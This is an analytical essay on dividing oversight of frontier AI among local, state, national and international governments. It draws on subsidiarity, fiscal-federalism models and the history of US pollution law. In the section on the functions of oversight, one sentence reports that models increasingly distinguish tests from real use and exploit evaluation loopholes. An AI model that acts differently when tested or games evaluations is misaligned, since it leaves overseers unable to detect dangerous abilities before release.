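# Matching Frontier AI Oversight to the Right Level of Government

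## The question of which government should oversee frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing text to producing images and computer code, and other firms often adapt it for their own uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines general-purpose AI in roughly this way. Governments at several levels have begun to oversee these models, or want to, but they disagree about who should do what.

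Some harms from AI spread further than others. The cooling fans in a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI models, can keep neighbours awake. A hiring system sold to employers across a country might mark down applicants from one ethnic group. A model might give someone with little training in biology enough help to start a pandemic. Most people would make the town responsible for the noise, the nation for the hiring system, and a body with a wider reach than any nation for the pandemic. Matching oversight to how far each harm spreads is a sensible place to start, but a nation may be slower to act than one of its own states, and no world body can order a company to change its model.

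In the United States, the question of how to divide AI oversight between the states and the federal government went from abstract to practical after the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI regulation in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the federal government should oversee frontier models because of the threats they pose to national security and economic stability. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, also calls for federal safety standards, but would let states and localities keep their existing authority over health and public safety.

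### Spillovers and levels of government

A spillover, or externality, is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction or jurisdiction that causes it. Suppose that requiring quieter fans at the data centre would lead the operator to build a smaller site, costing the town $3 million in tax revenue, and that the quiet would be worth $2 million to the town's residents and another $2 million to people in the next town. A council that answers only to the town's residents will refuse the fans, because those residents would lose $3 million to gain $2 million. A county council that answers to both towns will require them, because the total benefit is $4 million. The county has internalised the spillover because it represents everyone who gains or loses from the decision.

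A larger government is not always better. The same county council also answers to people thirty miles away who can't hear the fans, and they can outvote the town on a matter that affects only the town. Economists formalize this trade-off in the decentralization theorem, which Wallace Oates published in 1972.

The levels differ in power as well as size. Cities and counties mostly control land and buildings. American states, Canadian provinces and German *Länder* have their own legislatures and some powers protected by a national constitution. Nations control borders, armies and intelligence services. The European Union makes law that binds its member countries. International bodies mostly have only the authority governments agree to give them. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016) point out in *Subsidiarity in Global Governance* that such consent can be too slow and cumbersome when circumstances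 change.

Some public bodies don't fit into this hierarchy of governments. School districts and water authorities each do one job, and their boundaries often cut across those of cities and counties. A body that only tests AI models could work the same way, at whatever scale suits testing.

### The functions of oversight

"Oversight" covers at least seven separate jobs:

1. Gathering information: finding out what companies are building, what their own tests showed and what has gone wrong.
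2. Setting standards for how companies build, test and release models, or for how customers use them.
3. Testing models for dangerous abilities and for weak safeguards.
4. Authorising release, which includes the power to refuse it.
5. Responding to incidents while the damage is still going on.
6. Enforcing the rules, through investigations, fines and orders.
7. Compensating victims.

One government need not handle every task in overseeing frontier AI. In *Decentralization and Subsidiarity* (1998), the economists Breton, Cassone and Fraschini explain that a constitution assigns powers to levels of government, and that a power, meaning the authority to make policy in some field, can be divided. The central government can hold part of the authority over education, for example, while the provinces hold another part. They call this concurrency.

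AI oversight looks like a good candidate for division among levels of government, because its seven jobs need different things. Testing needs rare skills, and a result from one place is valid everywhere, so fifty states repeating the same test would mostly waste money. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Compensation is better suited to local oversight, because an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejected needs a court or agency within reach, and the evidence is likely to be at the employer's office. Incident response needs both local and central oversight, since a hospital with a failing system needs help on the spot, but only someone who sees reports from many hospitals will notice that the same fault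 caused all the failures.

*Subsidiarity in the Age of AI*, from CAPP-USA, the American affiliate of a Vatican foundation, similarly separates setting standards from applying them. Its model is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which sets common rules for the whole EU and keeps enforcement close to the person affected. This is an advocacy piece, but the division it describes is workable. However, a local enforcer who cannot see the central tester's results may not know what to look for, and when two levels of government share responsibility, each can assume that the other is monitoring.

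For now, companies do much of this oversight themselves. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law.

### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot achieve the aim adequately. Its modern form comes from Catholic social teaching. Pope Pius XI set it out in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical on economic and social order. He complained that individualism had wiped out the associations that once stood between the person and the state, leaving the state overwhelmed by the burdens they had carried. He granted that, in changed conditions, only large associations could now do many things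 that small ones used to do. But he called it "an injustice and at the same time a grave evil" to give a higher association what lesser ones can manage, and he held that the state should keep to tasks that only it can perform.

By lesser bodies, Pius largely meant guilds and professions, not cities and provinces. The use of his principle to divide work between levels of government came later. Panara, a scholar of public law, notes that the Latin *subsidium* means assistance, so the higher body has a duty to help the lower one as well as to leave it alone. Comparable ideas are much older than the encyclical. Follesdal, in *Subsidiarity* (2025), finds one in the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who assigned the care of people unable to care for themselves first to the family, then to the community, and to the ruler only when both had failed.

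Present-day versions of subsidiarity usually require a higher authority to pass two tests. The European Parliament, in *The principle of subsidiarity*, calls the versions that bind the EU necessity and added value. Necessity means that lower levels of government cannot sufficiently achieve the objective. Added value means that the higher level would do better because of the scale or effects of the action. No town can keep an AI model from helping to start a pandemic, so a national agency easily passes the necessity test in that case. But an agency with no staff able to examine a model would fail the added value test, so the town's inability to do the job would not justify giving it to that agency.

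The result of the necessity test then depends on the objective. Ohio can probably achieve fair treatment for job applicants in Ohio by regulating employers there. But no state can create a single national market in hiring software, so choosing that objective decides the test in advance. Whoever words the objective therefore largely determines the level of government. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch raise this problem against versions of subsidiarity that take agreement on goals for granted, and Follesdal concludes that the principle gives specific guidance only once someone has supplied the ultimate objectives. This seriously limits subsidiarity's usefulness for AI, where people disagree about whether the goal is safety, innovation, fairness or national strength.

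A legislature that applies the tests must also predict what the lower governments would do if it stayed out. Bermann (1994), in *Taking Subsidiarity Seriously*, describes this as speculation as well as judgment. He proposes treating subsidiarity chiefly as a procedure that requires the higher body, before acting, to look into what the lower ones could do and explain why that would not be enough.

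When it is unclear which level of government should handle a task, subsidiarity leaves it with the lower level, and whoever wants to centralise must make the case. How much this protects local government depends on how strong that case must be and on whether local government can do the work. Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, observe that most definitions apply the presumption only to units capable of handling the problem, so if few local bodies qualify, the principle will mostly centralise. Breton and colleagues cite research showing that from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s people invoked subsidiarity to justify wider powers for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and only in the 1990s to restrain it. Subsidiarity could easily favour centralisation again with frontier AI, since hardly any city can evaluate a model. CAPP-USA would respond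 by training municipal officials and funding local ethics boards, which makes sense for overseeing a hospital's diagnostic software but less sense for testing models for biological weapons knowledge.

#### Efficiency and self-government

People who agree on the presumption in favor of local government can still disagree about the reason for it. One reason is efficiency, since local governments usually know local conditions and wishes better. On this view, a task should move up to a central government when that would get better results. Another reason is that a community's self-government is valuable in itself, so local decisions may be preferable even when central ones would work better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes this distinction from Follesdal's work and uses it to ask whether an AI system could itself hold public authority. If such a system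 outperformed every human institution, efficiency would always favor moving tasks up to it, and the value of self-government would be the only reason not to.

Bermann lists several benefits of local decision-making, including accountability, political liberty, flexibility and the preservation of distinct identities. Some of these, such as flexibility, are forms of efficiency, but accountability is harder to reduce to it. Suppose a state's voters want a human being to review every automated rejection of a job applicant, and a national rule without that requirement would produce slightly fairer hiring at lower cost. On the efficiency reading, the national rule is better. On the self-government reading, the state may keep its own rule, because slightly fairer hiring is not a strong enough reason to take the decision away. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch think subsidiarity adds something distinct only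 in a strong form like this, where it can override some good reasons for centralising. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish from the advice to give each job to whoever does it best.

Self-government has a limit, however, and the pandemic is well beyond it. A town that votes to live with a noisy data centre is deciding for its own residents, but a town or country that votes to tolerate a model capable of helping someone start a pandemic is deciding for several billion people who had no vote. Even on the strong version, serious harm to outsiders can defeat the presumption. The two readings therefore agree on the pandemic and differ on the hiring system, where a state's own residents bear much of the effect of its decisions.

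### Where a harm is caused, felt and preventable

A harm can be called "national" because of where someone causes it, where people suffer it or where someone could stop it, and these places may differ. Arguments about the right level of government often go straight from "this harm is national" to "the national government should deal with it".

| Harm | Where it is caused | Where people feel it | Where someone can prevent it |
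|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre noise | At the site | Within earshot | At the site, through a permit or a noise limit |
| Biased hiring system | At the vendor that designed it and the employers that rely on it | Wherever those employers recruit | At the vendor, for every customer at once, or at each employer separately |
| Pandemic begun with a model's help | At the developer, and wherever the person misusing the model works | Potentially everywhere | At the developer before release, and at later points such as suppliers of laboratory materials |

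For the noise, all three places are the same, and hardly anyone disputes that the town should deal with it, at least until the sound crosses the town line. For the hiring system, the places can differ. A state can protect applicants by regulating employers in its own territory, wherever the vendor is, but correcting the system at the vendor would protect applicants in every state, including those whose legislatures have not addressed the problem.

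Of these examples, the pandemic has the greatest distance between where the harm occurs and where it can be prevented. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The people best placed to prevent the harm worked at a handful of companies, and they had to act before release, because a company cannot recall the copies of a model once it has published it for anyone to download.

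A government with authority over such a company, whether a state or a national government, can therefore limit the danger in ways that other governments cannot. Its own residents might make up one in two hundred of the people at risk, or fewer, so nearly all the benefit of a strict rule would go to people who cannot vote for it. The burden of slower releases and extra testing would fall on the company's owners, staff and customers, many of whom may also live elsewhere. An international body could represent everyone at risk, but it would still need that government to give the company orders.

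## The decentralization theorem and a rule for spotting mismatches

When a government can give orders to an AI developer but its residents are a small fraction of the people those orders would protect, it faces an extreme version of an old problem in public finance. Economists first studied this problem for services such as parks, schools and policing. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that when towns offer different services at different tax rates, people can move to the town that suits them, so many small governments may serve varied tastes better than one large one. In *An Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*, Tiebout (1961) asked what arrangement of governments would be best if efficiency were the only aim. Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, proposed that the government paying for a service should cover the same area that benefits from it. Albert Breton worked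 on a similar matching idea in the 1960s and later criticized the theorem that grew out of this work.

Oates's theorem concerns local public goods, which are services that everyone in a district shares, such as street lighting. It assumes that a central government cannot supply the service more cheaply than local governments can, and that none of the benefits cross district borders. *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, by Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, quotes Oates's conclusion that welfare will then "always be at least as high (and typically higher)" if each district has the level of service that is efficient for it than if all districts have the same level.

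Each district could choose whatever single level of provision the centre would choose. A district government that serves its residents will choose a different level only if they gain from it, and without spillovers nobody outside the district loses. Oates states the assumptions about costs and spillovers, but the argument also depends on local governments serving their residents and on the centre providing the same level everywhere.

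Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, offers the practical guideline that services belong at the lowest level of government whose territory contains their benefits and costs. He applies it to regulation as well as spending, and notes that a service one country treats as local may be national in another. The guideline resembles subsidiarity but is clearer about what to measure. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe subsidiarity as mainly a legal and political concept that may not give a clear answer on economic grounds.

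### A model with two districts

*Centralized Versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Besley and Coate, 1999) restates the theorem in a model small enough to work through by hand. Two districts have equal populations. Each resident has an income y and pays p in tax for each unit of a public service in their district.

Let the service be the inspection of automated hiring systems. A district provides an amount g of it and its neighbour provides h. Residents sometimes apply for jobs across the border, so they care about both. The average resident's well-being is

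(1 − m) ln(y − pg) + m[(1 − κ) ln g + κ ln h]

Here y − pg is the income left after tax, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight residents put on inspection as opposed to private spending. The spillover κ (kappa) is the share of their concern for inspection that goes to inspection in the neighbouring district. It runs from 0, where residents care only about their own district, to 1/2, where they care about both equally. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before.

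Under local choice, each district sets g to suit its own residents and takes h as given. A little more inspection costs them (1 − m)p/(y − pg) in lost private spending and gains them m(1 − κ)/g in protection. The district stops where the two are equal, which gives

g = m(1 − κ)y / [(1 − mκ)p]

With no spillover, this equals my/p, so the district spends a fraction m of its income on inspection. As κ rises, g falls, because more of the benefit of each inspector goes to people next door, and the district doesn't count their benefit when it decides how much to spend. A district with m = 0.3 spends 30% of its income when κ is 0 and less than 18% when κ is 1/2.

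Oates's central government picks one level for both districts. That makes h equal to g, so the square bracket shrinks to ln g and κ disappears. If the districts have weights m₁ and m₂, the best common level is

g = (m₁ + m₂)y / 2p

The centre therefore doesn't underprovide, however large the spillover. But it provides what would suit an average district, which may not suit either of the two real ones.

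In this worked example, y and p are both 1, one district is relaxed about hiring systems (m₁ = 0.2), and the other is cautious (m₂ = 0.4). No real population would spend a fifth of its income on inspecting software, but large numbers keep the arithmetic easy. The centre gives both districts 0.3. The last column below adds up well-being across the two districts and expresses the gap between the oversight systems as the rise in everyone's income that would increase well-being by the same amount.

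| Spillover κ | Relaxed district, local choice | Cautious district, local choice | Both districts, central choice | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.300 | Local, by 2.4% of income |
| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.375 | 0.300 | Local, by 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.348 | 0.300 | Local, by 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.149 | 0.318 | 0.300 | Central, by 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.300 | Central, by 6.2% |

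The centre does better than local choice once κ exceeds about 0.23, but the districts provide too little well before that point. At κ = 0.2, for instance, the efficient amounts would be 0.24 for the relaxed district and 0.36 for the cautious one, and both districts provide less. Local choice is still better there, because under a common level of 0.3 the relaxed district loses more than the cautious one gains. A spillover therefore justifies moving a task up only if it is large compared with the differences between districts. If the two districts had identical tastes, any spillover would favour this centre, and if their tastes were far enough apart, local choice could be better at every value of κ.

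The assumption about costs also matters. In the example with no spillover, the centre would do as well as the districts if its inspections cost about 8% less than theirs. Sharing the results of AI model tests could save much more than that, which would be a reason to test centrally even if the model's harms were entirely local.

### Whether a central government must be uniform

Local choice does better in the upper rows of the table only because the centre has to give both districts 0.3. Besley and Coate find the reason for this restriction unclear. Oates's argument for local government fails if a well-informed, well-meaning centre can vary both services and taxes, because that centre would match local choice when κ is 0 and improve on it whenever κ is positive. At κ = 0.2, for example, it would set the efficient levels of 0.24 and 0.36.

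In *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, Breton objects that Oates makes the centre uniform by definition, because Oates would count a central government that reproduced what each district would choose as a federal system. Actual central governments vary their policies a good deal. Breton's examples include Canada's federal government, which pursues different fisheries objectives on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and French prefects, the state's officials in the regions, who adapt national policy to local conditions. A centre can also set a minimum standard and leave the rest to the provinces, as Canada does with public health insurance.

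Oates answers that a fully flexible centre is conceivable but unlikely. A central agency has trouble finding out what people in each place want. Even if it knew, voters would press for equal treatment, which would make it hard to give one area more than another. Some evidence supports him. Agrawal and colleagues describe a Norwegian reform that loosened central rules on how localities divided their grants among services. Spending then began to follow local demand in a way that researchers had not seen before. A reform in Bolivia that gave localities larger grants and more say over investment had a similar effect. In both countries central control had been suppressing local differences, although a better-designed central policy might have suppressed fewer of them.

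Breton credits the economist Paul Seabright with the weaker claim that central systems *tend* to be more uniform. This is easier to believe than the claim that they must be, but Breton doubts it too where there are several levels of government, because uniformity may be what citizens want. Few people would like their right to a passport to depend on where they live.

Much of the uniformity in frontier AI comes from the product, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. A model-level rule, which covers how companies build, test and release models, therefore changes what users get in every state, whichever government makes it. A relaxed state and a cautious one can't each have the amount of pre-release testing they prefer unless the company produces separate versions, so local choice loses the advantage it had in the upper rows of the table. Use-level rules, which cover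 what people do with a model, can vary by state. For example, one state can require employers to have a person review every rejected application while its neighbour does not. Oates's argument therefore supports local control over the uses of AI much more strongly than local control over how companies build it.

### How central legislatures choose

If a central government need not provide the same level of service everywhere, the case for local government has to rest on some other weakness of central government. Besley and Coate look for that weakness in politics. In their fuller model, each district elects a representative to a central legislature, which can give the two districts different amounts of the service and pays for both out of a common tax.

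They consider a legislature that does not cooperate, where one representative, chosen at random, decides everything. This represents a bare majority that takes as much as it can for itself. Suppose both districts have m = 0.3 and there is no spillover. Each wants an inspection level of 0.3. The representative in power gives the home district 0.6 and the other district nothing, though residents of both pay the same tax. A spillover narrows this gap because home voters now care about inspection in the other district. At κ = 0.1 the split is 0.54 to 0.06, and at κ = 1/2 each district gets 0.3.

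A legislature whose members seek the greatest joint benefit can still provide too much inspection, because of how voters choose their representatives. The common tax spreads the cost of a district's inspections over both districts, so its residents pay only half. They therefore elect someone who wants more inspection than they do, knowing that the legislature will compromise. With no spillover, both districts in the example elect representatives with a weight of 0.46 and end up with 0.46 units of inspection when they wanted 0.3. Neither district would gain by electing a more moderate representative on its own.

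These failures change the result for identical districts. With Oates's uniform centre, such districts should centralise as soon as any spillover appears. When m is 0.3 in both, Besley and Coate's model has local choice ahead until κ reaches about 0.23 with the cooperative legislature and about 0.34 with the uncooperative one. (It is a coincidence that the lower figure matches the threshold in the earlier example.)

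Differences in taste cause further problems. Take the relaxed and cautious districts again, with κ at 0.3 and a cooperative legislature. The relaxed district elects someone who places no value on inspection, to hold spending down. The cautious district responds by electing a representative who places a weight of 0.8 on inspection, twice that of its typical voter. The legislature settles on an average level of 0.4, which is what the cautious district's typical voter wants and twice what the relaxed district's typical voter wants. In Besley and Coate's simulations, the spillover needed to justify centralising rises as the districts become less alike.

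Besley and Coate reject Oates's main assumption but reach much the same pattern, with local choice better when spillovers are small and central choice usually better when they are large. This agreement is a reason to trust the pattern more than any particular threshold. The legislature in their model divides up a budget, but an AI safety rule hands out much less money than a road programme. For AI, the closer parallel is a majority that places the costs of a rule on states without the votes to stop it.

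Political parties could make local governments take more account of their neighbours. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues extend Oates's theorem to cases with spillovers and find that local provision can still beat central provision if local governments are elected and national party leaders control who may stand. Such leaders want votes everywhere, so they have a reason to drop a mayor who harms the next town. Data on education and health in 135 countries over 30 years broadly support this. This effect of parties would explain why earlier research on decentralisation is so mixed: infant mortality fell in Argentina where local government was strong, but most public services in Vietnam improved after the government abolished elected district councils. The effect is probably weak in American states, where primary voters choose the candidates and many scholars class the two main parties as decentralised.

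### When a larger spillover helps local choice

*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) shows that larger spillovers don't always strengthen the case for centralization, even if the central government is well-meaning and provides the same level of service everywhere, as Oates assumes. The effect depends on which system spends more. If local governments together provide more of a service than the central government would, there is more of it to spill over, so residents gain more from an increase in the spillover under local choice.

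This can happen when demand is elastic, so that a district with a strong taste for the service buys a lot of it. Suppose a total amount G of the service is worth 2θ√G to a district, measured in income, and θ is 2 in one district and 7 in the other. Without spillovers, the districts choose 4 and 49 units, for a total of 53. A centre that must provide the same amount to both would choose 20.25 units for each, for a total of 40.5, and local choice is better by 12.5 units of income. If 5% of each district's service reaches the other, the advantage of local choice grows to 13.0.

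The finding only slightly weakens the rule that large spillovers favour central control. Koethenbuerger proves that, in this family of cases, a rise in spillovers can favour local choice only where local choice is already better, so once central control is better, it remains better as spillovers grow. The effect also disappears when the value of the service is logarithmic. Still, an increase in spillovers, for example because more employers are hiring across state lines, doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for central control.

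A large spillover does not always require the central government to take over the task. Agrawal and colleagues describe Oates's remedy of a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of the cost of a local service. In Besley and Coate's model, if districts are identical and each treats the national tax that funds the grant as fixed, a grant covering a share κ of the cost leads each district to choose the efficient amount. Neighbouring governments may also bargain. Breton thinks coordination can internalise spillovers where it is easy, but he warns that its difficulty varies with trust between officials, clashes of personality and the temptation to leave the work to others.

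A matching grant would suit a public testing laboratory, whose costs appear in a state budget. It is harder to see how one would work for a rule that makes a private company do the testing, because the state pays little of the cost. A grant to the state would leave most of that cost with the company.

### Benefit shares and cost shares

*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) extends the theory from spending to regulation by asking how far the effects of pollution travel. If a tonne of emissions has the same effect on everyone wherever it is released, the central government should set the standard, or countries should set it together if the effects are global, as with greenhouse gases. If the effects stay within one locality, the locality should set it. Most pollution does some damage locally and some in neighbouring areas, and Oates thinks this calls for some form of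 central intervention, though generally not for the same standard everywhere. The legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey had already proposed in 1996 that the reach of a harm should determine who regulates it, a rule they called the matching principle.

The reach of a harm shows only who benefits from regulating it, however, and the costs of regulation also cross borders. A town that builds a park pays for it, but much of the cost of testing an AI model may fall outside the state that requires the tests.

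A simple test can take in both. It is an illustration, not a published theorem. Let a proposed rule have total benefits B and total costs C, counting everyone affected anywhere. The jurisdiction considering it receives a share b of the benefits and bears a share c of the costs. If its government counts only its own residents, it will adopt the rule when

bB > cC

which is the same as B/C > c/b. Efficiency requires only that B > C, or B/C > 1. The government's decision therefore depends on the ratio of the two shares.

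**When b is smaller than c, the jurisdiction regulates too little.** Suppose a rule would bring $300 million in benefits and cost $100 million, and a state would receive 10% of the benefits and bear 50% of the costs. The state would gain $30 million and lose $50 million, so it would refuse the rule even though the world would be $200 million better off with it. It would accept only if the benefits were more than five times the costs. The town that refused quieter data-centre fans had a milder version of the same problem, because it would have received half the benefit and borne the whole cost.

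**When b is larger than c, the jurisdiction regulates too much.** Suppose the shares are reversed, so that the state receives 50% of the benefits and bears 10% of the costs, and a worse rule has benefits of $60 million and costs of $100 million. The state adopts the rule because it gains $30 million and pays $10 million, but everyone taken together is $40 million worse off. This is cost exporting, or adopting a rule whose costs fall largely on people who have no vote in the jurisdiction.

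**When b equals c, the jurisdiction decides correctly, however small both shares are.** A state with 1% of the benefits and 1% of the costs would adopt the $300 million rule, because it would gain $3 million and lose $1 million. It would reject the $60 million rule, because it would gain only $600,000 for the same cost. Both decisions are right for the world, although 99% of the effects fall outside the state.

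The equal case departs from the usual reading of Oates. Under his guideline, a government should be large enough to contain all the benefits and costs, which means both shares equal 1. That is sufficient for a correct decision, but on this test it isn't necessary. The objection that a state contains only a small share of the people a rule would protect is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the state's share of the costs. That share is not obvious for California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters.

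The test doesn't require knowing B or C. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a model is to help start a pandemic, but we can roughly estimate where the victims would live and who would pay for the precautions. A mismatch also doesn't always lead to a mistake. A state whose cost share is five times its benefit share will still adopt a rule whose benefits are fifty times its costs. It will wrongly reject only rules whose benefits are between one and five times their costs.

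Governments also choose how strict to be, and even a modest mismatch between a state's shares of the benefits and costs changes the result. Suppose that making companies spend $s million on testing prevents harm worth $20√s million. The efficient amount is $100 million, which prevents $200 million of harm. A state whose benefit share is half its cost share would require only $25 million. A state whose benefit share is twice its cost share would require $400 million, which prevents $400 million of harm and so leaves no net gain. A state with equal shares would require $100 million, whether both shares were 1% or 90%.

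Some costs are easy to leave out when estimating c. If the state with 1% shares had to spend $5 million of its own money enforcing the good rule, it would bear $6 million in costs for a $3 million gain, so it would do nothing. Very small jurisdictions may therefore neglect good rules even when their share of industry's costs matches their share of the benefits. A company's threat to leave has a similar effect. The state would lose jobs and taxes that another state would gain, so the loss counts heavily in the state's decision even though it largely cancels out in the total across states.

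The shares also depend on whose benefits and costs decision-makers count. A national government nominally has b and c equal to 1 for effects inside its borders. But suppose the states behind a legislative majority would receive 60% of a rule's benefits and bear 20% of its costs. If their representatives ignore everyone else, the majority will pass any rule whose total benefits exceed a third of its total costs. This is the problem of Besley and Coate's uncooperative legislature, and moving the decision to the national level would not solve it.

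## Pollution control in the United States as a test of matching

Pollution law is the best-studied attempt to apply these ideas to regulation instead of public spending. Butler and Macey designed their matching principle for pollution law. In *Externalities and the Matching Principle* (1996), they argued that the federal government had taken on many problems whose harms weren't national in reach.

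They sorted the main problems by how far the pollution spreads. Smog mostly harms the metropolitan area that produces it, so they would leave it largely to local or regional bodies. A toxic waste site contaminates the ground and water around it, so it is a local or state matter, although the federal Superfund programme directs the clean-up of the worst sites. Air pollution that crosses state lines calls for federal involvement, as does acid rain, which can fall hundreds of miles from the power stations that cause it.

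Sorting by type of pollution is only a first approximation. Los Angeles lies in a basin that traps much of its smog, but in the Northeast smog drifts across several small states. A waste site on a river between two states is less local than one in the middle of Nevada. Applying the principle properly requires tracing where the pollution from each source goes.

### The race to the bottom

Supporters of federal environmental law often fear that states will compete for factories by loosening their standards until every state has dirtier air than its residents want. The legal scholar Richard Revesz thinks people confuse this "race to the bottom" with the spillover problem. A state could attract industry by allowing heavy pollution that never crosses its border, or keep its own air clean by encouraging power stations to build tall chimneys near the downwind border, which send the pollution into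 the next state. Revesz (1996), in *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*, calls the spillover argument for federal action "analytically unimpeachable" and the race argument unsound.

He argues in a 1997 essay, *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, that a state in effect sells companies the right to operate there, and that companies pay taxes and follow its rules in return. We normally think competition between sellers is good, so anyone who believes in a race to the bottom has to explain why competition between states is different.

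Revesz relies on a model that Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, companies' capital moves freely between many jurisdictions, workers don't move, and pollution doesn't cross borders. Each jurisdiction chooses a tax on capital and a limit on total emissions. A looser limit attracts more capital, which raises wages. Competition pushes the tax down to the cost of the public services that companies use, so a jurisdiction gains only higher wages from new capital. It therefore loosens its limit only if the extra wages are worth more to residents than the clean air they give up. If a looser limit would add $4 million in wages but take away clean air that residents value at $5 million, the jurisdiction keeps its limit, which is also the right decision for the country.

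The result changes if the new capital would also bring $2 million in tax beyond the cost of serving it. The jurisdiction would then gain $6 million for $5 million of damage, so it would loosen the limit. This would be a mistake for the country, because other places would lose the $2 million in revenue. Conversely, a state that subsidises a prestigious factory loses money on each extra dollar of capital, so it may set its limits too strictly. Revesz also cites work on industries with large economies of scale, where competition can make standards either too lax or too strict. He concludes that there is no general case for federal minimum standards, since a federal maximum would sometimes be the better remedy.

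He argues that even if a race existed, a federal environmental standard would only shift it to other policies. A state that had attracted factories with lax pollution rules while keeping strict worker safety rules might respond by relaxing the safety rules. Stopping the race completely would mean taking almost every tax and regulatory decision away from the states. This argument goes too far as an objection to any particular standard, because a state may have no other rule it could relax to attract factories as effectively.

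The evidence mostly favours Revesz. Writing in the magazine Resources, Oates describes three studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration returned much environmental management to the states. None found that states lowered their standards to compete, and state spending on environmental programmes kept rising. But federal laws still set minimum standards throughout the decade, so the studies can't show what states would have done without those minimums.

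States can also apply to run federal programmes themselves, which gives them considerable freedom over permits and enforcement. Chang, Sigman and Traub (2007), in *Endogenous Decentralization in Federal Environmental Policies*, found that greener states took over water pollution and hazardous waste programmes sooner. If states mainly wanted this freedom in order to be lax, greener states should have been slower to apply. The paper also cites a study of workplace safety in which states that ran the federal programme enforced it less aggressively than the federal government did, so the pattern may not hold in every field.

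Daniel Esty was less willing to trust competition between states. In *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* (1996), he argued against Revesz and other supporters of decentralisation that real states, unlike the jurisdictions in the model, have limited information and often compete strategically. He also argued that environmental harms vary too much in reach for either states or the federal government to be the right regulator in general. Because a regulator could be too large or too small for a problem, he wanted several levels of government to share the work. Adler's *Jurisdictional Mismatch in Environmental Federalism* (2005) finds both errors in American law, with the federal government active where it has little reason to act and largely absent where pollution crosses state lines.

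### Uniform standards for local pollution

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the main example of the federal government doing too much. Congress told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set nationwide limits on the concentrations of pollutants in the air, even for pollution that stays close to its source. Two years later, the Clean Water Act left states to set quality standards for their own waters. Oates finds the contrast puzzling, since rivers cross state lines at least as obviously as smog does. The difference was a little smaller in practice, because the 1972 law also gave the federal government control over the technology standards behind each polluter's permit.

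Uniform standards can be very wasteful when the cost of meeting them varies from place to place. In 2000 the EPA proposed cutting the arsenic limit for drinking water by 80%. Oates reports that compliance would cost less than $1 per household a year in a large system such as New York City's and more than $300 in some small rural districts. The EPA expected the rule to save about 20 to 30 lives a year nationwide, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true number could have been zero. Arsenic in one town's water supply doesn't harm the next town, so a small district that kept the old limit would have imposed the risk only on its own residents.

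Oates would have a national agency study how dangerous arsenic is and what removing it costs, and then let each community decide what to do. Revesz similarly sees little reason for every state to repeat the same risk assessment, but thinks centralisation saves much less when governments set the standard. The same division would suit AI, with central testing and local rules on use.

Local freedom also produces experiments. Under the Clean Air Act, many state and local governments tried emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Oates doubts that Congress would have created its successful national market in sulphur permits in 1990 without that experience.

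### Taller chimneys

Revesz argues that federal air standards may have increased the pollution that crosses state lines, even if they reduced pollution overall. The standards limited the concentration of pollutants in the air at each place, so a state could meet them by sending its pollution elsewhere. At least fifteen states adopted plans that allowed a plant to emit more if it built a taller chimney.

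States had a reason to favor tall chimneys before 1970, because the smoke made fewer of their own residents ill. The new law gave companies a reason too, because a taller chimney could bring the local air within the federal limit and save them part of the cost of cutting emissions. In 1970 the United States had two chimneys over 500 feet high. By 1985 it had more than 180, including 23 over 1,000 feet. Companies might have built some of these anyway, but the states' plans show that the federal standards encouraged them.

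Congress restricted the use of tall chimneys in 1977 and prohibited states from contributing significantly to violations of the federal standards in other states. The EPA then interpreted the prohibition so narrowly that it had little effect. The agency said it couldn't predict the effects of a source more than 50 kilometres away, and rejected downwind states' forecasts from longer-range models. It didn't count pollutants that changed chemically on the way, which excluded most acid rain. It also gave no protection to a downwind state whose air still met the federal standards, even if upwind pollution was using up the room the state had kept for new industry.

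Kentucky had little protection from pollution blowing in from Indiana. A power station just across the border emitted 6 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million BTU of heat, with no pollution controls, while a Kentucky utility had spent $138 million on equipment to cut its own emissions to 1.2 pounds. In parts of Kentucky, the Indiana plant accounted for almost half of the pollution that federal standards allowed. Kentucky complained and lost, and when Revesz wrote in 1996, no downwind state had ever succeeded in restraining pollution from upwind. The federal government later became stricter, and in 2014 the Supreme Court upheld an EPA rule limiting emissions that cross state lines. In 2024, however, the court suspended a newer rule while states and companies challenged it.

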